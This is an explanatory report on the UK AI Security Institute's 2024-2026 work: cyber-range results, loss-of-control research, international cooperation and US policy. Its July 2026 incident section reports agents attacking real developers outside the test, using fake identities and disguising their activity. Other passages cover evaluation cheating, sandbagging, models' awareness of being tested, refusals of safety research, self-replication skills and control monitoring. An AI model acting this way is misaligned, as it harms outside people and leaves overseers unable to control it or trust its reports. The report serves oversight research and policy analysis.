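| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI announced the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Each model began with a computer connected to the network but no login details for it. Its only instruction was to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator account that controlled the research department's Windows machines. Both models, which are general-purpose OpenAI systems, formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments and wrote or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

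*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to break into the range, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to last much longer.

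The result was partly due to a misconfigured router, which let the models make their connections look as though they came from inside the company. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into its externally facing machines. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have got through the outer defences. It is still strong evidence about the inner ones, since GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and never succeeded.

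Zorz lists several other conditions that helped the models:

- The institute had turned off their cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have had the same help.
- Automated security software protected the machines, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- Staff had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.
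- The software lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these, because somebody in a real company might notice an intruder who had been experimenting on the network for 15 hours. In April the institute had said it would build ranges with live monitoring and incident response, but Zero Energy provides only part of that. The range was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. However, the institute thought that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the attack could each have improved the models' results.

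Cheating is another problem with scores from cyber ranges. In July 2026 the institute found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. That month it also found that agents on a range had attacked real people and organisations, which is mainly evidence about loss of control.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so defenders have to prepare in the time that open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

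AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it.

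The estimate slightly oversimplifies the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, was about five months behind on the short tasks. But it was more than seven months behind on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the best hacking model even then. The institute gave less weight to ranges such as The Last Ones because it had so few of them, but a range is closer to a real attack than a short task is.

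Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker who can afford dozens of attempts with a weaker model may not need the strongest one.

The institute warned against using the comparison to predict how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview or the Astra models. Kimi K3's average on The Last Ones in July was five steps short of Mythos Preview's April result.

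### Output before and after the renaming

The AI Security Institute published about two blog posts a month in the year before it was renamed and three or four a month in the 20 months after. Its technical staff grew faster, roughly tripling after May 2024, so it was not publishing more per person. Many of the posts also just announce partnerships or software.

Reports on individual models appeared less regularly. In November and December 2024 the two institutes published joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The blog's titles suggest that it then had no post about the hacking or weapons-related abilities of a single named model until April 2026. The Trends Report, published during that gap, covered trends and did not compare products. Anyone looking for test results on a particular model in 2025 had reason to think that the security mandate had brought more secrecy.

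Since April 2026 the institute has named the models in its cyber reports and often published quickly. Nine of its posts between January and October 2026 have "cyber" in the title. Since the renaming, only the two October studies have mentioned biology in their titles, and no post title has mentioned chemistry.

### What the tests changed

The testing has had its clearest effects on safeguards. Anthropic, for example, redesigned its misuse filters after British and American testers attacked them. Outside testing has since become routine at some companies. OpenAI had both internal and external testers attack GPT-6 Astra, fixed the weaknesses they found, and checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked. In OpenAI's own tests, the model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. British testing explains at most part of that improvement,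 since OpenAI also used new training methods and its own automated attacks.

There is much less evidence that tests have affected releases. No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed, restricted or cancelled a model because of a British test result. The institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for hacking, and Constantin reports that the institute thought the Zero Energy results supported this rating. The test may have influenced the safeguards on the public version, but neither OpenAI nor the institute has said so.

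Results also reach defenders. After the Zero Energy report, the NCSC told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's own engineers used frontier models to search its cloud systems for security mistakes. The government's cyber coordination centre worked with the institute on a similar study.

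### What the weapons results leave out

AISI does not disclose the details of its most dangerous biology and chemistry tasks, because they could help someone misuse a model. It also does not name the models behind most of the scores it publishes. The institute checks models against the danger thresholds that their developers have set. It has published the outcome for hacking in the case of the Astra models, but has not published any outcomes for biology and chemistry.

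The public results therefore show that models give better troubleshooting advice than most experts do, but not whether any model could take someone all the way to a usable weapon. That would also depend on steps the results don't cover, such as getting the materials and making enough of the agent. It is also unclear whether knowledge from Dstl or the intelligence agencies has made the tests more realistic. The expectation that it would was one of the main arguments for a security mandate.

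Keeping the tasks secret is easy to defend, but the institute could still say whether a named model had passed a developer's threshold without revealing the testing methods, much as the Huawei board did in its yearly judgements.

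## British research on loss of control since 2025

The UK institute's research on loss of control grew after February 2025, contrary to what securitisation theory would predict for a risk with no enemy behind it. In July 2026, models in one of the institute's own hacking tests began targeting real people, which made the risk less hypothetical.

### An awkward problem for security agencies

Intelligence agencies usually try to find out who means harm and what they can do, then deter or stop them. This works poorly for an AI model that acts against its operators' wishes. The model has no foreign backers whose messages GCHQ could intercept, and threatening to retaliate against it would be pointless. Its developer, usually a friendly company, holds most of the evidence about how it came to behave that way. The remedies are mostly better training and tighter limits on what the model can access,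 and secret intelligence helps little with either.

Security officials have long dealt with a similar problem, trusted employees who turn against their organisation. They restrict each person's access, keep logs, and assume that somebody will eventually betray them. Researchers on "AI control" treat models in much the same way. They assume that a model may be working against its users and ask whether the safeguards around it would still hold. The UK institute (AISI) published a paper on evaluating such safeguards in April 2025 and a software library for control experiments that October, according to its index of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*. By July 2026 it had a Control Red Team testing the systems that frontier AI companies use to monitor their own models.

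### Self-replication and deliberate underperformance

In spring 2025 the institute released RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself without human help. The model would have to obtain computing power, copy its files onto it, start the copy and keep it running. If it succeeded, its developer could no longer stop it by switching off one machine. RepliBench is meant to detect these skills as they emerge. It measures only ability, and a model could have all of the skills without ever using them unprompted.

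Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The institute's 2025 trends report found that models could sometimes do this when told to. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), there was no evidence yet that models did this spontaneously or had tried to replicate themselves.

Sandbagging can also undermine misuse testing. If a model hid its knowledge of viruses, testers would report a low biological risk, and users might discover the knowledge after release. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging. It used an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that may be hiding their abilities and another team tries to identify those that are.

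Testing what a model will do is harder than testing what it can do, because a model may misbehave in only a few of the many situations where it has the opportunity. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It reports no confirmed sabotage, but two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the safety research.

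In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on an improved version of this test, which it ran on four newer Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. It again found no unprompted sabotage, and Mythos Preview almost never refused. The institute also added a test that starts the model partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it continues.

### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds research by other organisations. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants from the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. New partners joined at the same time, bringing total funding to £27 million. If all of that went to the first 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000.

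### The July 2026 incident

The test that went wrong was meant to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. Staff ran seven models a total of 122 times across the two networks, and each agent had to find a protected piece of data. Staff had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from systems outside the test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules.

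On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. The cause was an agent running Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing software. It had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

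The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

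The incident was a partial loss of control. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and staff did not know about it for up to three days. Once alerted, they stopped the agents easily, ending every run within an hour.

The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was about how to evaluate such agents safely. By October the company was blunter about its own model, calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

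The AI Security Institute accepted some of the blame. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. A week before the discovery, it had described a warning sign in which a model given an accidentally impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. That attempt had also set off a security alert. Faulty tasks do not fully explain the July incident, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside it.

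The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and strengthened its security with help from the NCSC. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and live monitoring can flag or block an agent's actions. Staff also check that a task can be solved by the intended route. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported in August, and arranged for METR, an independent testing organisation, to review the incident.

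### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if the institute had invented them for the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access.

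When an agent's record of its work on a long task becomes too long for the model to process, the software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and in others they stopped and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

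Better information changed Mythos 5's answers much more than its actions. With about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it simply carried on with the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs. That test was slightly unnatural, because the summary contained conflicting information and such an order would normally come from the user or the developer.

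Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would cause real harm. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and actions.

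Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5's most common one was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Another was that a fair exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

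All of these arguments favoured continuing the attack. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. Järviniemi and colleagues called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. Their evidence for this is indirect, since they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

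They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly defined target, to find out whether the behaviour was a one-off. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Where a model held back, the table also gives the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
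|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might have attacked if doing so had been easier. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in most runs, so its figure may be too low. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might be more careful with real ones.

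### When a model suspects a test

The newer Anthropic models in the table behaved far better than Mythos 5. They also reasoned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two explanations cannot be separated using Järviniemi and colleagues' data, because training and test awareness changed at the same time.

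The problem has since worsened. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

If a model behaves perfectly in 100 test runs but suspects a test in 96 of them, only four runs are evidence of what it does when it suspects nothing. A model that misbehaved half the time when unsuspecting would still behave perfectly in all four about once in 16 attempts (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). If the model had suspected nothing in any of the 100 runs, the same perfect record would make a misbehaviour rate above about 3% unlikely.

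A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, and Anthropic encourages its models to do so. In a post on the online forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) pointed out that the company had not shown how far Mythos 5.2 does this. Anthropic had examined the model's internal activity during behavioural audits and found signs in 43% of them that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But it gave little indication of how large the influence was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

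More realistic tests would help, but they are difficult to build. In April 2026 the institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. The agent identified the organisation running it despite the institute's countermeasures.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argued that if tests before release reveal less, developers will have to rely more on monitoring models in use. It called for gradual releases and better handling of incidents. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

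### How the work compares with misuse testing

The UK institute does not appear to have published how it divides its budget or technical staff between types of risk. The Alignment Project's total is a poor guide to that split because it is not an annual sum.

About 17 of the institute's roughly 70 posts between the renaming and late October 2026 were mainly about loss of control, judging by their titles and summaries. About as many dealt with weapons, hacking, crime and the safeguards against them. In the year before the renaming, only two or three of 23 posts concerned loss of control. The institute has also been unusually open about its recent work on the subject. It disclosed the July incident within about a week of discovering it and later published results for each named model, which it rarely does for biology.

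### Label, people or civilian home

The prediction that a security body would drop this research was therefore wrong, at least in Britain. The security label may have protected the research. Peter Kyle stressed loss of control in his Munich speech and kept it in the remit. The July incident also gave security agencies a reason to care. Supply-chain attacks are a familiar threat to the NCSC, and the defences that worked would also have worked against a human attacker: careful review and isolation of suspicious code. By December 2026 a security think tank was publishing on the subject too. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argued that the ability to detect loss of control had fallen behind what AI can do.

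The American experience is evidence against the security label being the main reason for Britain's research on loss of control. The US centre also received a security mandate in 2025, but it has published no direct test for loss of control. It is also part of a civilian agency, so being in a civilian body does not by itself explain the difference. However, the American mandate of June 2025 did not include loss of control, and the US centre has much less money than its British counterpart.

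In August 2024, six months before the renaming, the institute already had staff planning research on how developers could argue that future models were safe, with a focus on loss of control. The later studies share some researchers. Four of the six people who investigated the July incident had also worked on the sabotage study published that April.

The research probably continued because the British mandate allowed work on loss of control and the institute already had the specialists and money to do it. The directors seem to have mattered less, since the research continued under Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, and under Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who were running the institute by November 2026. The institute was also growing throughout this period, so it may never have had to choose between this research and its hacking tests.

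## International cooperation between the institutes since 2024

Since 2024, the ten members of an international network have kept working on methods for testing frontier AI. Britain and the US have exchanged results on particular models mainly with each other. Governments have made the least progress on common rules for the companies that build the models.

### The first meeting in San Francisco

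Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy and Germany had signed the founding statement but did not become members, and Kenya took the final place.

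The institutes' technical staff first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US centre as chair. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations. They could agree on how to assess risks but could not make rules for developers. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) says the hosts hoped the network would help avoid "a patchwork of global governance" that might slow innovation.

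Governments and charities also announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent. That total includes only one year of South Korea's and Australia's annual pledges. The US government's $3.8 million was to come from USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed in 2025. The hosts announced no common budget for testing models.

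On the same day, the US centre announced the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members are all American agencies. The taskforce was therefore responsible for weapons and hacking tests from the start, while the network began with subjects its members could discuss openly.

### Three rounds of joint tests

| Published | Led by | Models | Subjects | American role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, questions in 14 languages | Joint leader |
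| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking | Input and analysis on hacking |
| July 2025 | Singapore and UK | Names withheld | AI agents: fraud, leaks of private information, hacking | None |

In the first round, three institutes gave the same model the same tests and got different scores. On school mathematics problems, Singapore's team scored the model at 89.9%, the UK's at 94.8% and the US's at 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the model's reasoning length and extracted its final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

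The gap was wider on a reading test because the US institute had written more detailed instructions for the model. It scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, while Singapore's institute scored it at 77.5 and the UK's at 73.3 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *A Pilot Testing Exercise*, 2024). A nine-point gap could easily reverse the ranking of two models tested by different institutes. The tests were easy and the model was public, so this round was useful only for improving methods.

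The second round examined whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts or checked machine translations of them. Singapore ran the tests, another language model marked the answers, and people who knew each language checked the marking. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker, with results within about 10% to 15% of those in English. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that the human reviewers also found marking errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

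The third round tested agents. In one task, a user asked the agent to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user about it. Agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, and the best result in any language was about 57%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In the earlier tests of ordinary conversation, the best results reached about 99%.

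Those pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also counted an agent as failing if it refused a harmless request or used its tools incorrectly. The two judge models disagreed with the human markers on about 23% and 28% of tasks. In the hacking tests, which the UK, Australia and the EU ran, software faults affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed. The organisers' main aim was to examine testing methods, and these problems are useful warnings for anyone designing a test.

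The US did not take part in the third round, which the network published about six weeks after Howard Lutnick renamed the US centre. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for later rounds and found none.

Adan and colleagues also examined what each member did in the three rounds. The institutes that led a round also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third round, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Money alone does not explain this division of work, because Canada is much richer than Kenya and there is no record of it running a model in any round either. It is unclear whether either country wanted a larger role. A member that only translates prompts and marks answers learns something about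 testing but may still be unable to repeat the test at home.

### The Paris refusal

The network published its second round on 10 February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris. The next day about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI, but Britain and the US refused to sign.

JD Vance warned in his speech in Paris that heavy regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government denied that it was following Washington and said it had not signed because the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Both governments had signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, so their refusal to sign in Paris was a clear break. However, the Paris text was not binding, and signing it would not have required any developer to submit a model for testing.

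Technical cooperation continued after the refusal. The network met again in Vancouver in July 2025. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Australia and Canada led work on a research agenda for AI-generated content, which the members published for that summer's meetings. The EU's AI Office ran part of the third joint testing exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

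### A new name and new guidance

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "Safety", which both institutes had already dropped from their own names. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

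The US centre was still in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting, but its stated aims had changed. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre was taking part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also promised to keep advocating for US interests in the network's discussions.

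The members published the results of the San Diego talks in February 2026. They agreed that testers should decide in advance what they are measuring, publish their methods, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. They did not settle how much testers should publish about dangerous abilities, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

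They planned to meet again days later at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where they hoped to agree on priorities for the next stage. The summit drew delegates from more than 100 countries and focused on the benefits of AI and inclusive growth, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The network does not appear to have published an account of its meeting there. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted little progress on international governance from the summit and described smaller and regional gatherings as more promising.

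The members last met in Seoul in July 2026, where they completed their first guidance for independent testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES (the network's new initials), gives practical advice on choosing existing tests, getting a model's best performance and finding errors in the results. For example, it tells testers to check automated marking against human judgement on a sample of answers. All the members had had problems with automated marking in the earlier rounds.

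The guidance excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of uplift, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Governments most need these methods to judge misuse and loss of control. The network chose to start with the tests that new testers will probably run first, and it planned to cover agents next. The members share methods, but after nearly two years their written guidance covers only the simpler ones.

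The guidance also builds openly on a draft from NIST, so the US is still influencing the network's methods. These methods could eventually affect rules too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and common methods would make that requirement easier to apply.

### How secrecy limits sharing

When a government classifies a test or its results, people in another country need security clearance and an approved computer system to see them. Their government usually also needs an agreement with the government that classified the material. Recipients must get the classifying government's permission before passing the material to anyone else.

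Britain and the US have exchanged intelligence under standing agreements since the 1940s. Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined them in what became the Five Eyes alliance. Only four of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes belong to the alliance. The US has agreements with other network members, including Japan and South Korea, on protecting military secrets, but these do not give them the same routine access to intelligence. A separate US law protects nuclear weapons information, and a 1958 treaty allows Britain and the US to exchange it.

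Suppose the NSA gave the US centre a hacking test based on a method that American spies still used. With permission, the centre could send a model's score to the UK institute. The UK institute could not forward it to Singapore without American agreement, although Singapore has helped lead all three rounds of the network's tests. An alliance therefore makes sharing quicker among its members, but its rules can stop them from sharing with non-members.

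There is no public example of this happening between the institutes. The network's record suggests that countries outside the alliance can still exchange material that is private but unclassified. In the second round, France contributed a hacking benchmark it had developed for internal use, and the UK institute ran it. The Canadian institute later argued for as much openness as possible about methods, but thought testers should withhold sensitive material on weapons, hacking and jailbreaks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

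Companies can also restrict sharing. A developer that gives two governments access to an unreleased model may not want eight more to examine it. This helps explain why the network mostly tested models that anyone could download.

### Britain and the US after the renamings

In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed a memorandum promising joint tests and staff exchanges. By the end of that year they had published joint pre-deployment tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They do not appear to have published another joint report on an American model since.

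Both institutes kept testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's products in 2025, but it is unclear from the companies' accounts how closely the two institutes worked together. Joint testing before release may have continued privately, although outsiders cannot tell how often.

The institutes have continued to work together, although politics has complicated their relationship. In September 2025 the two governments included a partnership between the institutes in a wider technology deal. The US suspended the deal that December over trade disagreements, according to press reports. Seven months later the institutes published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

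The institutes tested Kimi K3 when it was already available as an online service, whereas their 2024 tests took place before deployment. Publishing was probably easier because they did not have to protect an American company's unreleased product. Their public exchange of results has therefore moved from American models to a Chinese one.

### Contacts with China

China has never been a member of the network, although it signed both the Bletchley and Paris declarations. In February 2025, Chinese institutions presented their own counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The UK institute has some contact with China, but it does not appear to have published a joint test with a Chinese body. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, a magazine article for PoliticsHome, describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with both the US and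 China.

The US has dealt with China at a higher political level. Officials from the two countries discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents.

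The US and Chinese statements differed slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange in November (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither statement, as quoted in these articles, specified what would count as an incident or who would answer a call.

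Those details matter if one country's AI agents break into the other's networks and officials have to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments needed to start talking regularly before such a crisis. An incident channel is also easier for rivals to accept than inspections, because neither side has to reveal how it tests its models or what they can do. The US rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001 partly to protect its secrets.

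### Why cooperation changed

Some international cooperation has continued despite critics' claim that the security framing ended it. The network still meets and has produced guidance, and the US and China have opened a new channel because they both see AI as a security problem. But critics can point to real losses. The US dropped out of the network's tests, the tests seem to have stopped, and the two institutes no longer publish joint reports on American models.

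The evidence better supports the claim that cooperation moved to smaller groups, but close allies were already handling sensitive work separately. In November 2024, when both institutes still had "safety" in their names, ten members were comparing scores on school mathematics while Britain and the US tested Claude for hacking and biological abilities on their own.

The change of government in the US explains the losses better than the security mandate does. Britain adopted its security mandate in February 2025 and still helped lead the network's largest round of tests that July, while the US, which adopted its own mandate in June, was absent. The main difference was that Lutnick had also told the US centre to resist foreign regulation and promote American dominance of standards. The centre's small staff and its new work on Chinese models may also have contributed.

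Technical progress has probably also had some effect on cooperation. Translating a set of questions into ten languages takes months, and by mid-2026 governments were worried about AI agents that could attack whole computer networks. Testing those agents requires expensive simulated networks and, for the strongest models, the developer's permission. Even if the institutes had kept no secrets from each other, they would have found it hard to give all ten members an equal part in that work.

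## US testing moves towards the NSA and the White House, April to December 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organisations, mainly to help them defend computer systems. Two months later President Trump signed an order that gave the NSA the lead role in assessing models' hacking ability. By November, officials at the US centre were reporting informally to the White House.

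### Why Mythos changed the administration's position

In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

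The Washington news site NOTUS reported that Mythos then alarmed intelligence officials. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, worried about what it could do to the financial system. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, took his concerns seriously and helped reopen contact with the company.

Officials also wanted to use the model themselves. By early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt Anthropic's new models despite the Pentagon's label, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The NSA was using the latest version of Mythos by June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

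A government opposed to regulation probably found it easier to act on hacking than on biological weapons or loss of control. The danger to banks was immediate, and the model that threatened them could also find the flaws they needed to fix.

The administration was still divided over how far to go. An early draft of the order included a request that developers give 90 days' access to their models before release. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). The Brennan Center cites press reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, played a major part in the delay. Sacks dropped his opposition once the access period was cut to 30 days. Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony.

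### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* divides the work as follows. (CISA is the cybersecurity agency inside the Department of Homeland Security.)

| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Write a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The national cyber director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department through NIST |
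| Decide that a model is a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other Pentagon officials |
| Design a voluntary scheme for access to covered models | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | The same officials as for the test |
| Choose "trusted partners" for early access | Developers and the government | Not specified |

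NIST therefore has a say in how the test works, but the order does not list it among those the NSA's director should consult about a particular model. The requirement that the commerce secretary work through NIST's director was not in the early draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

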